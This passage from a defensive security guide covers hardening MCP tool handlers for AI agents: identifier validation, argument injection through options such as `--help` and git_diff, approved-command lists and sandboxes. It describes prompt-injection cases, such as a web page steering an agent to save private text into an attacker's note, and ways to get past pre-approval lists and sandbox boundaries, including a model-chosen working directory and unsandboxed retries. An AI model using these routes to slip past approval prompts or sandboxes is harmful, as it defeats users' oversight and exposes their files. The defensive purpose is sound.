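        refuse("No such note. Call list_notes to see your notes.")
    return note
```

Each value in the table passes every step above its own row:

| Step | Value | Reason for refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode once | `"n41` | The JSON is incomplete |
| 2. Type and length | `["n41"]` | It is a list |
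| 3. Match the whole string | `../n43` | It contains dots and slashes |
| 4. Look up the record | `n99` | There is no such note |
| 5. Check the caller | `n43` | The note is Bob's |

The JSON parser does all the decoding an ordinary argument needs. An identifier inside a web address needs one round of percent-decoding, which `parse_qs()` performs in the example above. An address can also contain the same parameter twice, as in `?pid=41&pid=43`, and some libraries return the first value while others return the last. If the handler checks one value and passes the whole address to another component, that component may use the unchecked value.

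The type matters because some languages convert values silently. In JavaScript, a list can pass a test that a developer wrote for strings:

```javascript
const id = ["../bob/todo"];       // a list with one element
id.includes("..");                // false: no element equals ".."
`/srv/notes/alice/${id}`;         // /srv/notes/alice/../bob/todo
```

The length limit is worth having even though this pattern already allows at most seven characters, because many patterns set no maximum and some take extremely long to match against a long string.

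Many small servers look up a record by testing whether a file with that name exists. Since `../bob/todo` does exist, these servers need the pattern to prevent the traversal. If a server looks up records in a table instead, `../n43` would have no entry, and the pattern mainly produces a clearer error message and keeps strange characters out of logs.

After the checks, the handler should open the file named in the record. A new record can't be looked up yet, so the server should generate its ID.

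The last two steps share an error message on purpose. If the server returned "not yours" for `n43` and "no such note" for `n99`, Alice could find out which IDs other people's notes have. The drawback is that Alice can't learn from the model's reply that she needs to ask Bob for access. On a server where people often share notes, a more helpful message might be worth the leak.

When a tool takes the IDs of both an object and its parent, the handler also has to confirm that the object belongs to that parent. If `read_comment(note_id, comment_id)` confirms that Alice owns the note but then loads the comment by `comment_id` alone, she can pass her note `n41` with the ID of a comment on Bob's note and read that comment.

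### Patterns that accept too much

A pattern in a JSON Schema isn't anchored by default: it accepts any string that contains a match. The pattern `n[0-9]+` therefore accepts `../n41`. Adding `^` at the start and `$` at the end is the usual correction, but it has problems of its own. Python's `re.search()`, which also looks for a match anywhere in the string, shows the common mistakes:

```python
re.search(r"n[0-9]+", "../n41")                # matches: no anchors
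re.search(r"^n[0-9]+|draft$", "n41/../n43")    # matches: each anchor covers one option
re.search(r"^n[0-9]+$", "n41\n")               # matches: $ allows a final newline
re.search(r"^n\d+$", "n٤١")                    # matches: \d includes Arabic digits
re.search(r"^[A-z]+$", r"bob\todo")            # matches: A-z includes the backslash
```

The expression `re.fullmatch(r"n[0-9]{1,6}", value)` rejects all five values.

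JSON Schema recommends JavaScript's rules for patterns, under which `$` normally matches only at the very end of the string. Python's jsonschema library uses Python's rules, under which `$` also matches just before a final newline. The same schema can therefore reject `n41` plus a newline on one server and accept it on another.

A single newline at the end of a file name is usually harmless, though it may prevent the server from finding the record. A newline in the middle is worse, and Python's `$` also allows one there if the developer has switched on multi-line mode. GitLab describes a vulnerability in skillctl, which inserted skill names into Git commit messages. A name that contained a newline could add a line to the message, such as one crediting a false co-author. A containment check would not have caught this attack, because the name never reached a path.

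Digits from other scripts are more likely to cause confusion than traversal. Python's `int("٤١")` returns 41, so a server may treat `٤١` and `41` as the same record in one place and as different records in another. If it blocks record `41` by comparing strings, `٤١` gets past the block. The string method `isdigit()` also accepts the superscript `²`, which `int()` rejects with an error.

### What an enumeration can guarantee

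When there are only a few valid values, the schema can list them in an enumeration:

```json
"folder": { "type": "string", "enum": ["work", "garden"] }
```

The handler can then use the value as a key in its own table of directories, so none of the model's text becomes part of a path. This works well for short lists that rarely change, such as folders or output formats. Sun and colleagues point out that such lists protect a tool only if they are complete. A developer who forgets a folder will get complaints and may be tempted to accept any string.

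Some model providers can also force the model's output to follow the schema. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software running it excludes every token that would break the schema. After `"folder": "`, only tokens that can start `work` or `garden` remain. If the provider enforces enumerations and the output isn't cut short, the model can't write `../bob` as the folder.

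That guarantee covers only what one model writes under one provider's software. Bob can still send a `tools/call` message by hand, and another host may connect to the same server without constrained output. Providers also differ in which parts of JSON Schema they enforce, so a `pattern` may have no effect where an `enum` does. The server usually can't tell how a call was made, so the handler has to compare the value with the list again, which takes one line of code.

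A value from the list can also be the wrong one. If Alice asks the model to file a note under "recipes", a model limited to two folders has to pick `work` or `garden`. Adding a value such as `other` gives the model a better option. Listing every note ID in the schema is rarely a good idea, because the list takes up context and goes out of date as soon as someone deletes a note. The list also has to be different for each user, and if the host fetched it an hour ago, it may include notes that Alice is no longer allowed to read.

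### Sequential and random identifiers

If the IDs are consecutive numbers, Bob can find other people's notes by counting. On a server with a million notes and no ownership check, a program that sends 100 requests per second can copy all of them in under three hours. Random identifiers make this much harder. The table assumes the same million notes and the same speed:

| Identifier | Possible values | Average guesses to find a note | Time |
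|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive number | 1 million | 1 | Immediate |
| Six random lowercase letters or digits | 36⁶, about 2.2 billion | About 2,200 | 22 seconds |
| 128 random bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 3.4 × 10³² | About 10²³ years |

The average number of guesses needed to find a note is the number of possible identifiers divided by the number of notes. With so many notes on the server, a six-character identifier barely slows an attacker down, even though it looks random to a person. With 128-bit identifiers, finding a note would take about 10¹⁶ years on average, even at a billion guesses per second.

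A long identifier can have fewer than 128 random bits. In the common UUID format, version 4 has 122, which is still plenty, while version 7 begins with the time of creation and has at most 74. The bits must also come from a generator meant for security, such as Python's `secrets` module, because someone who sees enough output from the ordinary `random` module can predict what follows.

With random identifiers, the server also catches copying mistakes that it would miss with short handles, since a 128-bit ID with one wrong digit will almost certainly match no record. `secrets.token_urlsafe(16)` gives 22 characters from an alphabet of 64 that includes the hyphen, so about one ID in 64 starts with a hyphen. If such an ID is passed to a command as an argument, as a Git revision name is, the command may read it as an option. `secrets.token_hex(16)` avoids this by using only digits and the letters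 a to f, but its IDs are ten characters longer.

None of this replaces the ownership check, because an attacker may not need to guess an identifier. Identifiers appear in links, logs, screenshots and error reports. An agent also keeps them in its context, where a prompt injection can make the model include one in an e-mail or a web request. Once Bob has the ID of Alice's diary, the ID's length no longer protects the diary. If the server checks permissions, it can withdraw Bob's access without changing the ID. Otherwise, Alice has to move the diary to a new ID.

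Bob can also attack with the ID of one of his own notes, so he doesn't need to guess or steal one. He puts the ID on a web page with an instruction to save the summary to that note. If Alice's agent complies and the server checks only that the note exists, the server writes her text into a note that Bob can read. The ownership check refuses the call because the agent is logged in as Alice, who doesn't own the note.

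Some services give access to anyone who has a long random link, for instance so that people can open a shared document without an account. This can be reasonable if the link expires and the owner can cancel it. It suits agents less well than people, because an agent may pass the link to any of its other tools. A server that has already identified the caller does not need to rely on the link alone.

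## How a value can be read as a command-line option

When a handler passes a value to another program, that program may parse it as an option, even if the value is a valid file name or identifier and arrives unchanged. Alice's search for `-5` failed this way, and a random note ID that starts with a hyphen might too.

### How a program finds its options

When one program starts another, it passes the new program a list of strings, known as its arguments. For a search that also prints two lines on either side of each match, `search_notes` might pass this list:

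```python
["grep", "-r", "-C", "2", "milk", "."]
```

Grep identifies options by their spelling because nothing in the list marks them. `-r` and `-C` are options because they start with a hyphen. `-C` needs a value, so grep takes the next string, `2`. The remaining strings, `milk` and `.`, are operands, in this case the text to look for and the directory to search.

The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, has guidelines for telling options from other arguments. According to its rationale, these rules are common but not universal, and many of the standard commands historically used a shared function, `getopt()`, to apply them. One rule lets users combine short options after a single hyphen. In an example from Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options*, the command `ls` reads the file name `-hello` as the options `-h`, `-e`, `-l` and `-o`.

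Moving the value to the end of the argument list doesn't help much. The version of grep on most Linux systems accepts options after operands, and Git's manual documents the same behavior for some Git commands, though it advises against relying on it.

Suppose Alice has a note on command-line tips and asks her agent where she mentioned `--help`. The original handler passes `["grep", "-r", "--help"]`. Grep prints its own help text and reports success, and the tool returns that text as if it were lines from Alice's notes. Unlike the search for `-5`, this one gives the model no error to react to.

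### Why avoiding the shell isn't enough

Security guides usually recommend starting other programs without a shell. The notes server does this, which prevents command injection. A shell receives one line of text, splits it into arguments and acts on special characters such as semicolons. Sun and colleagues found a handler in bytebot that put a file path into such a line without escaping it, so the shell could run part of the path as a command. If a handler passes a list of arguments instead, a value such as `milk; date` stays a single string.

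Grep interprets its own options, after any shell has processed the command. The shell commands `grep -r --help` and `grep -r "--help"` give grep the same list of arguments, because the shell removes the quotation marks first. Python's `shlex.quote()`, which makes a string safe to include in a shell command, returns `--help` unchanged.

The independent server git-mcp-server, which is separate from the Model Context Protocol project's mcp-server-git, had a command injection flaw and later an argument injection flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* describes how the server inserted unchecked values into shell commands. According to Glama's *Changelog*, version 2.1.5 of June 2025 replaced every call to Node.js's `exec` function with `execFile`, which takes arguments as a list. This was the right fix for command injection. In September 2026, OSV's *git-mcp-server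 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reported that three of the server's tools, `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show`, accepted revision values that start with a hyphen. Git could read these values as options and write files outside the repository. OSV lists versions up to 2.15.3 as affected.

A handler can also undo the benefit of a list by building it badly. The server mcp-server-kubernetes controls Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, through a command called `kubectl`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39884* (2026) explains that its `port_forward` tool joined the model's values into one string and then split the string at every space. The server's other tools passed proper lists. NIST classifies the fault as argument injection, since no shell was involved. The same mistake on the notes server would look like this:

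```python
("grep -r " + query).split(" ")

# query "oat milk"       ["grep", "-r", "oat", "milk"]
# query "milk --help"    ["grep", "-r", "milk", "--help"]
```

The first query is harmless, but after the split, grep looks for "oat" in a file named `milk`. The second starts with an ordinary letter, so a check for a leading hyphen would accept it, but the split then creates an option. Splitting is unnecessary here because the handler had the values separately before it joined them.

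Windows passes a new program its arguments as one string rather than a list, and each program splits the string by its own rules. If the program is a batch file, Windows runs it through the system's command shell even when the handler supplied a list. Several popular developer tools are batch files on Windows, so a handler that is safe from command injection on Linux may not be safe there.

### How `git_diff` could overwrite a file

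Among the faults that Cyata reported in the reference Git server, next to the path faults described earlier, was an argument injection with the number CVE-2025-68144. It affected `git_diff`, which compares the current files with a branch or an earlier version, and `git_checkout`, which switches to another branch. Cyata reproduces the vulnerable handler, which has a single line of code:

```python
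def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=3):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

Like the `repo.git.add()` call that later fixed `git_add`, `repo.git.diff` runs the real Git command. The developer expected `target` to be a name such as `main`, but if it was an option, Git applied it. One of the command's options writes the comparison to a file instead of returning it, and replaces the file if it exists. Without a revision to compare with, Git wrote only the changes that the user hadn't staged. Often there were none, so the file ended up empty.

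The model would receive an empty result, which normally means nothing has changed. The server also labels the tool as read-only and non-destructive in the fixed code that Glama's *git_diff* reproduces. A host can use such labels to decide which calls need the user's approval, but they describe what the developer meant the tool to do, and an injected option can make them false.

MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025) rates the fault's severity at 6.3 out of 10, based on serious damage to files but no leak of their contents. In an attached assessment, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, found no exploitation as of December 18, 2025, but considered the attack easy to automate. VulnCheck's advisory gives a score of 8.7 to a fault in git-mcp-server that does almost the same thing. VulnCheck counts the overwritten files as part of the vulnerable system, while MITRE's record counts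 them as part of a different one. VulnCheck also assumes that the attack needs no action by a user, so I would not read the gap between the scores as a difference in danger.

Cyata reported the `git_diff` fault on July 6, 2025. Anthropic accepted the report on September 10 and released the fix on December 17. GitHub's advisory of the same title (2025) lists 2025.12.18 as the first fixed version, one day later than the version in MITRE's record. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the findings on January 20.

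The fixed handler makes two checks before it calls Git:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
    raise BadName("cannot start with '-'")
repo.rev_parse(target)     # raises BadName unless the revision exists
```

A comment in the code explains that the maintainers kept both checks, rather than only looking up the revision, because somebody could create a branch named after an option by manipulating the file system. Git's own commands refuse to create branches whose names start with a hyphen, but Git can store a branch as a small file, and an agent with a separate file-writing tool might create that file directly.

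The handler still passes the original text to Git after looking it up. `git_diff` could instead pass the commit hash that the lookup found, which can't start with a hyphen because it contains only digits and the letters a to f. This would also avoid a race if the branch changes between the lookup and the diff. `git_checkout` can't do the same, because checking out a hash instead of a branch name leaves the repository on no branch.

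The `context_lines` parameter was never a problem. It accepts only whole numbers, and the handler attaches the value to `--unified=`, so even a text value couldn't have become a separate option.

### The same fault in 2017

Git itself once had this fault in the way it started another program. To fetch a repository from an address beginning with `ssh://`, Git runs ssh, a program for logging in to other computers, and passes it the host name from the address. Hamano (2017), in *connect*, the change that fixed the fault, shows the resulting list, in which `-<anything>` stands for the host name:

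```c
{ "ssh", "-p", "22", "-<anything>", "command", "to", "run", NULL }
```

Git passed host names to ssh, which read a name beginning with a hyphen as an option, and some of ssh's options run a command. According to the release announcement in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2017/VULN233* (2017), an attacker could put such an address in a file that lists the other repositories a project includes. A victim who copied the project along with those repositories would then run a program of the attacker's choice. Git now refuses these host names, which the announcement says should not affect any real use. It also refuses repository names that begin with a hyphen.

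Two other version control systems, Mercurial and Subversion, released fixes for similar faults at the same time. *end of options* (2026), a survey of how developer tools call Git, adds a fourth, CVS. All four had passed a host name to ssh. The developers of these programs knew the command line very well, so I doubt that ignorance is the main cause of the fault. It may go unnoticed because code without a check works for every ordinary value.

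A milder case, from October 2022, involved Gitea, a web program for hosting Git repositories. Gitea passed the branch name from a page's address to Git. Forgejo's *Gitea < 1.17.3 git option injection explained* shows that when the branch name was `-h`, a harmless option, Git printed its usage instructions. In Gitea 1.17.3, the shared function that runs Git commands checks for such arguments and refuses to start Git if it finds one. Because the check is in the shared function, it also protects callers that don't check for hyphens themselves.

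### Marking the end of the options

Most Unix commands accept an option terminator, the argument `--`, after which they treat everything as an operand. It takes one more string to repair the search:

```python
["grep", "-r", "--", query, "."]
```

Now grep treats `--help` and `-5` as ordinary search text. For a notes search this is better than refusing hyphens, since Alice can search for anything. The terminator has to come after the developer's options and directly before the untrusted values. In `["grep", "--", query, "-r"]`, grep would look for a file named `-r`.

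Some programs don't follow the convention. POSIX requires `echo` to print `--` like any other text, according to a quotation in SuikaWiki's *--*. The file-searching command `find` takes directory names followed by tests and actions that also start with hyphens, so `--` can't stop it from reading a directory name that starts with a hyphen as a test or action. Some versions of ssh don't support `--`. Partly for this reason, Git and Mercurial checked the host name itself in 2017, while Subversion added `--` before it.

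A terminator also applies only to the program that receives it. If that program passes the value to another program, as Git does with host names, the second program parses it separately.

Operands can also have special meanings. Even after `--`, many commands take a single hyphen to mean standard input, the stream from which a program reads data when it has no file. A local MCP server often receives the host's messages through its own standard input, and a program that the server starts shares this stream unless the handler gives it a different one. If a tool ran `wc -- -` to count the words in a note, the command could wait forever or consume the host's next message. Git expands wildcards in file names without a shell, so a `git add` tool that receives `*.txt` stages every matching file. The path `../bob/todo` leads to Bob's list whether it comes before or after `--`.

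### Revisions in Git

In many Git commands, `--` already had another purpose, which was to separate revisions from paths. For example, `git log main -- soup` lists the changes to the file `soup` on the branch `main`. The separation matters when a branch and a file have the same name. Git can still read anything before `--` as an option, including the value in `git log "$revision" --`. In `git log -- "$revision"`, Git reads the value as a file path instead of an option or a revision.

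Git 2.24.0, released in November 2019, therefore introduced a separate marker, `--end-of-options`. A command with a revision and a path from outside needs both:

```python
["git", "log", "--end-of-options", revision, "--", path]
```

In Git commands that don't distinguish revisions from paths, `--end-of-options` means the same as `--`. Jeff King, who documented it in August 2019, wanted to be able to recommend it for "all their disambiguating needs". Git's documentation also advises using it when running `git rev-parse` to check whether a name refers to anything in the repository. Without it, Git could read the value a handler is trying to validate as an option.

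Adoption has been slow because Git added support for the marker one command at a time. *end of options* lists 2.30.0 as the first version in which `git rev-parse` accepted it, and 2.43.1, from February 2024, as the first for `git checkout` and `git reset`. Ubuntu 20.04 comes with version 2.25.1, which accepts the marker for `git fetch` but not for `git rev-parse`. An older Git reports an error and doesn't treat the value as an option, but the tool no longer works for users with that version.

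The same survey examined 19 package managers, the programs that developers use to download other people's code. Seventeen run the `git` command by default, and only one, Go's, uses `--end-of-options`. Go's developers added `--` before repository addresses in 2019, found in January 2026 that this didn't cover everything, and then added the newer marker throughout. The developers of Composer, a package manager for PHP, called the marker the correct fix for its fault. But Composer supports older versions of Git, so it refuses branch names with a leading hyphen instead.

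Most of the checks in these programs were added to fix reported vulnerabilities. Of the programs surveyed, only vcpkg had the terminator in its Git code from the start. Developers of a new agent tool have an easier job than Composer's developers because the new tool can require a recent version of Git.

### Other ways to separate values from options

The option terminator isn't always available, and some alternatives suit particular kinds of value better:

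| Defense | Example | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix with `./` | `wc ./-5` | Relative file names | Doesn't work for search terms or revisions |
| Bind with `=` | `grep -r --regexp=-5 .` | Values of long options | The command must have such an option |
| Refuse a leading hyphen | Refuse `-5` | Revisions, host names, identifiers | Rejects some honest values |
| Use a library | Read the files in Python | Simple jobs, or well-supported formats | The library may run the command itself |

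Adding `./` to the front of a file name such as `-5` means that the argument no longer starts with a hyphen but still refers to the same file. This works in `find`, and it also makes a lone hyphen an ordinary file name. An absolute path has the same effect on Linux. The containment check in `checked_path` returns an absolute path, so a handler that uses its result there needs no prefix. On Windows, many of the system's own commands use the slash to mark options, so an absolute path should start with a drive letter. The prefix doesn't work for search terms or revisions, because `./-5` is different text from `-5` and `./main` isn't a branch.

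Binding a value to its option, as in `--abbrev=10`, keeps the value inside an argument that begins with the option the developer chose. Git's manual recommends this "stuck" form for scripts. Writing the option and its value as two arguments often works too, but not if the value is optional. For example, Git doesn't treat `10` as the value of `--abbrev` in `git describe --abbrev 10 HEAD`, but it does in `git describe --abbrev=10 HEAD`. Some programs also reject a separate value that starts with a hyphen. For short options the equals sign is usually wrong, because many programs would include it in the value.

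Changing how the argument is written does not help if the option itself is dangerous. Git, Mercurial and ssh all have documented options that run a command named in their value, so a model that sets the value also determines which command runs.

Refusing values that begin with a hyphen is the simplest defense, and it works with every version of Git. It suits revisions and host names because almost no legitimate ones begin that way. The handler should check the final value, because if it accepts ` --help` and then trims the leading space, the value becomes an option after the check. The check also misses options that start with a different symbol. Several compilers, for example, respond to the argument `@settings` by reading further options from the file `settings`, and they do this before they look for a terminator.

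### Replacing the command with a library

A handler that never starts another program has no argument list to inject into. A few lines of Python can search Alice's notes by opening each file and looking for the query. This is slower than grep, but Alice is unlikely to notice with a few hundred notes. The developer then has to decide whether the handler should follow symbolic links, which `grep -r` skips when it finds them inside a directory.

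Replacing Git is harder, although libraries such as libgit2 and dulwich can copy and update repositories without the `git` command. Two package managers in the survey use such a library by default, Cargo with libgit2 and Poetry with dulwich. Nix, another package manager, reads local repositories with libgit2 but still runs Git to download remote ones, because libgit2 doesn't support the helper programs that supply passwords.

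Some libraries still run the command they appear to replace, so a developer has to check. In GitPython, `repo.git.diff` starts the `git` program. The Go library go-git starts `git` only for repositories at `file://` addresses, and its one published argument injection fault was in that part.

Libraries need their own security fixes. The Git project regularly finds new ways a hostile repository can cause harm, and each independent implementation has to add the same protections. GitPython, for example, lacked a boundary check, which caused the `git_add` fault. *end of options* argues that installing specific fixes is still easier than remembering a check everywhere a program calls Git. I find this persuasive for a large program with dozens of calls, but for a server with three or four, one shared function that builds the argument list may be less work.

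### Why a list of approved commands is weak

Many coding agents have a general tool that runs any command the model writes, rather than one tool for each job. Asking the user about every command is tiresome, so the host keeps a list of commands that run without approval, such as `grep`, `find` and `git`. In the simplest version, it looks only at the first string in the argument list:

```python
APPROVED = {"grep", "find", "git"}

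def needs_approval(args):
    return args[0] not in APPROVED
```

A program's name doesn't determine what it can do, because its options can change its behavior. In the `git_diff` fault, one option turned a comparison into a command that overwrites files. Other ordinary tools have options that start further programs. If the host checks only the name of the program it runs against a list of allowed programs, an allowed program can still start one that isn't on the list.

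The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025) that it used options of pre-approved commands to run its own code on three popular agent products without the user's approval.

To block the dangerous options, a developer would have to know all of them. Trail of Bits points out that common utilities have hundreds of options between them, and that blocking arguments altogether would make the commands useless. The same option can also have several spellings. Many Git commands accept any unambiguous abbreviation of an option, according to Git's manual, so `git commit --amen` means `git commit --amend`. Short options can stand alone or in a group, and their values can follow with or without a space. A filter that compares text has to allow for all of these forms, and a new version of the program can add an option that the filter doesn't cover.

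Listing the permitted options works better than listing the forbidden ones, because the host then asks the user about any option it doesn't recognize. An unknown abbreviation causes an unnecessary question instead of a security hole. But neither list protects against commands that normally run code. A test runner executes whatever the project's tests contain, so controlling its options achieves little if the agent can edit those tests.

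Trail of Bits recommends a dedicated handler for each command if the developer can't put the agent in a sandbox, which it considers the stronger defense. The model fills in a few parameters with definite meanings, and the handler turns them into arguments. For the notes server, this could look as follows:

```python
def search_notes(query, ignore_case=False, context=0):
    if query == "" or "\n" in query:
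        refuse("Search for a piece of text on a single line.")
    if type(context) is not int or not 0 <= context <= 10:
        refuse("Context must be a whole number from 0 to 10.")

    args = ["grep", "-r", "-F", f"--context={context}"]
    if ignore_case is True:
        args.append("-i")
    return run(args + ["--", query, "."],
               cwd="/srv/notes/alice", stdin=EMPTY)
```

The model can request a case-insensitive search, but it can't write `-i` or any other option itself. The `-F` option makes grep treat the query as plain text, so a search for `3.50` doesn't also find `3x50`. The company's own example for a similar search tool also puts fixed options first, then `--`, then the query. Without `--`, a dedicated handler would be as vulnerable as the original `search_notes`.

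The handler also gives the developer one place to run tests and record which commands ran. `--help`, `-5` and `milk --help` are good test queries, since each should return only lines that contain that exact text. However, handlers limit flexibility, because every new grep feature that Alice might want needs another parameter, and a coding agent that has to build unfamiliar projects will run commands that nobody has written a handler for.

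## What a sandbox limits and what it leaves open

A developer can't write a handler for every command that a coding agent might run, but the operating system can restrict what those commands read and write. These restrictions form a sandbox. The operating system enforces them when a process tries to open a file, so they apply whether the path came from `..`, an absolute name, a symbolic link or an injected option.

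### Ways to confine a tool

| Mechanism | What the operating system enforces | When the rules take effect | What a bad value can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The account's permissions on each file | The account applies from the start, but file permissions can change later | Open any file that this account may open |
| Container with one directory mounted | Other directories don't exist for the process | When the container starts | Reach the mounted directory and the container's own files |
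| Read-only mount | Writes fail | When the process starts with the mount | Read everything in the mount |
| Landlock, on Linux | A list of directories and permitted actions | When the process restricts itself | Do anything on the list, and a few things that Landlock doesn't cover |
| Seatbelt, on macOS | A profile of permitted files and connections | When the command starts | Do anything the profile permits |

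A container for Alice's copy of the notes server could start like this:

```bash
docker run -i --read-only --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/notes/alice,dst=/notes \
  notes-server
```

The process can read Alice's notes in `/notes`. Everything else it can read comes from the container image, which `--read-only` protects from changes. The notes remain writable because `save_note` writes to them. The developer could run `search_notes` in a second container with the notes mounted read-only, and an injected option that writes a file would then fail.

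Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. According to Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), the Linux kernel's guide to the feature, a process can later add restrictions but never remove any, and every process it starts inherits them. Files the process already had open stay usable, so a server should restrict itself before opening anything sensitive. Landlock can't block some actions, including `stat`, which returns a file's size and modification date. A traversal to `../bob/todo` could still reveal that Bob's list exists and when he last changed it.

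Salaün recommends applying whichever Landlock restrictions an older kernel supports, and the sample code continues without restrictions if Landlock is missing. That is reasonable for a program with other defenses, but a notes server that relies on Landlock to keep users from accessing each other's notes should refuse to start instead.

On macOS, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt profile that matches the user's selected mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The code editor Cursor also uses Seatbelt, and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* notes that Chrome and Apple's system applications do too. Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule for `/tmp` has to name `/private/tmp`.

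On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a single command its own view of the file system, much as a container does. Trail of Bits described Codex as using Landlock in 2025, but OpenAI's *Permissions* now lists Landlock only as a fallback. On Windows, Codex's strongest mode can run commands under separate accounts with few privileges.

None of these mechanisms checks what an option does in the program that receives it. A search for `--help` still returns grep's help text. The `git_diff` fault could still have emptied any file in the writable directory, including one of Alice's notes. If an injected option starts another program, that program runs under the same limits, so the result is much less serious than it would be on an unprotected laptop.

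### One process per user or one for everyone

Suppose each user of the notes server has a separate process. When Alice logs in, a small front program starts the container above and forwards her calls to it. The name `../bob/todo` gives the path `/notes/../bob/todo`, which resolves to `/bob/todo`. That path doesn't exist in Alice's container, so the call fails even though the handler never checked the name.

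Now suppose one process serves every user. It needs access to all the notes, so the operator mounts `/srv/notes` as `/notes`, and Alice's notes are in `/notes/alice`. The same name now resolves to `/notes/bob/todo`. The process has permission to open this file because it has to open it for Bob, so Alice can read Bob's list even though the sandbox is working as configured.

These are the results if Alice's agent makes the calls and the handlers check nothing:

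| Call | Separate processes | Shared process |
|---|---|---|
| `read_note("shopping")` | Alice's note | Alice's note |
| `read_note("../bob/todo")` | Error | Bob's list |
| `save_note("../bob/todo", "Buy milk")` | Error | Overwrites Bob's list |
| `read_note("../../../etc/hostname")` | The container's host name | The container's host name |
| `search_notes("--help")` | Grep's help text | Grep's help text |

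The sandbox protects the rest of the machine in both cases, but only separate processes protect the users from each other. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data.

The fourth row shows that a path traversal can still read the container's own files. A host name is harmless, but a traversal can also read a database password that a developer puts in the container image.

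Running a separate process for each of 1,000 users takes 50 gigabytes of memory if each process needs 50 megabytes. If only 40 users are active at a time and the front program stops idle processes, 2 gigabytes is enough, though users wait a little longer for their first call.

Landlock allows a cheaper arrangement, in which the server starts a short-lived process for each call:

```python
def handle_call(call, login):
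    folder = NOTES / login.user_id     # from the login, not the call

    def work():
        allow_only(folder)             # Landlock: can't be undone
        return run_tool(call)          # first use of the model's values

    return in_new_process(work)
```

The new process confines itself to Alice's directory before it reads the name. A real version would also have to let the process read the system's libraries and run grep. The server can't reuse the process for Bob because the restriction can't be lifted. If the operating system creates the process by copying the server, the copy includes the server's open files and any notes in its memory, so the server shouldn't keep other users' notes in either place.

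Threads in a process share memory, and Salaün points out that they are not security boundaries, so restricting one thread per user does not securely isolate users from one another.

Separate processes can still share resources outside the file system. If they all log in to a company wiki with the same account, a bad page identifier can retrieve a page that Alice has no right to read. The sandbox permits the connection because the tool needs the wiki. Separate processes, like separate directories, also do little against prompt injection, because Alice's process is allowed to open all of her notes.

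### When the model chooses the boundary

A sandbox is unreliable if the value that defines its boundary is unreliable. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* confirms that a fault in Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could make it treat a working directory generated by the model as the directory where the sandbox allowed writing.

For example, Alice might start Codex in `/home/alice/recipes`, expecting it to change files only there. The model then requests a command with `/home/alice/diary` as its working directory, and Codex builds the sandbox around that directory. The operating system enforces this boundary correctly, but the command can now change the diary, which is outside the project Alice chose.

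The version of `save_note` that took the user's name from the model had the same fault, and a better check on the file name would not have fixed either one.

Version 0.39.0 resolves the path and bases the boundary on the directory where the user started the session. The fault has a severity score of 8.6 under version 4 of the scoring system. The fault didn't affect the separate rule that blocked network access, so a command could write outside the project but couldn't send files away directly.

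Claude Code has a documented exception to its sandbox. If a command fails in the sandbox, the model may choose to request it again with a parameter that turns the sandbox off for that command. According to Anthropic, the user has to approve this retry in manual mode. But if the user has already approved all commands of that kind, the retry runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Someone who approved `curl` to avoid repeated prompts may not realize that this also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox.

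This differs from the Codex fault because the user can see the exception and switch it off. Claude Code ignores the parameter if `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to `false`. `failIfUnavailable` is also worth turning on, because by default Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the selected policy.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

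Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's own file tools follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. OpenAI says Codex's permission profiles don't govern MCP servers either. If Alice installs the notes server on her laptop and connects it to either agent, the agent's sandbox won't stop a traversal in `read_note`, however strict its settings.

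She can change this by wrapping a single MCP server, or all of Claude Code, in Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview. She can also run the agent and its servers together in a container or a virtual machine. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic considers it the strongest separation.

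By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user has added, but it can read almost every file on the computer, including files that contain passwords. An injected option that reads a file therefore works as well inside this sandbox as outside it, unless the user adds rules against reading.

Network rules partly determine whether the text then leaves the computer. Claude Code asks before a sandboxed command contacts a new domain, but allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` gives an attacker a place to send files. Network rules for commands also don't stop the agent from sending what it reads to the company that runs the model. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is more dependable. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's argument that credentials can't leak from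 a sandbox if they never enter it.

### When one tool obeys what another has written

In Cyata's route to code execution, one tool wrote Git's settings and another ran Git with them. Reviewing the tools one at a time could easily miss this. A reviewer of the file tool would find nothing wrong, and a reviewer of the Git tool might find the missing path checks but conclude that the worst result was a leaked file. Cyata first reported the unchecked paths on June 24, 2025, and the next day Anthropic marked the report as informative, a label for reports that need no immediate fix. Anthropic reopened it in July, after Cyata submitted the argument injection and the combination that ran code. Cyata doesn't explain the first decision, but the sequence suggests that the flaws looked much more dangerous when combined with the second tool.

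Trail of Bits found similar combinations in two of the products it tested. In one, the agent refused to create files without approval, but an option of an approved Git command could write a file, and an option of an approved search program could then run it. In the other, the agent's file-creation tool supplied a script, and its search tool ran the script through an injected option. Trail of Bits recommends asking the user when a chain of calls looks suspicious. This helps only if the host can tell such a chain from ordinary work, which also includes creating a file and then searching for it.

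Checking every pair of tools quickly becomes impractical. With ten tools, there are 90 ordered pairs in which one tool might write a setting or command that the other uses, and a user can add another server at any time. It is easier to list the files that supply settings or commands to each program the tools run, then check which tools can write to those files. The list should also cover programs that the user runs, such as an editor, because the user may open the project in one later.

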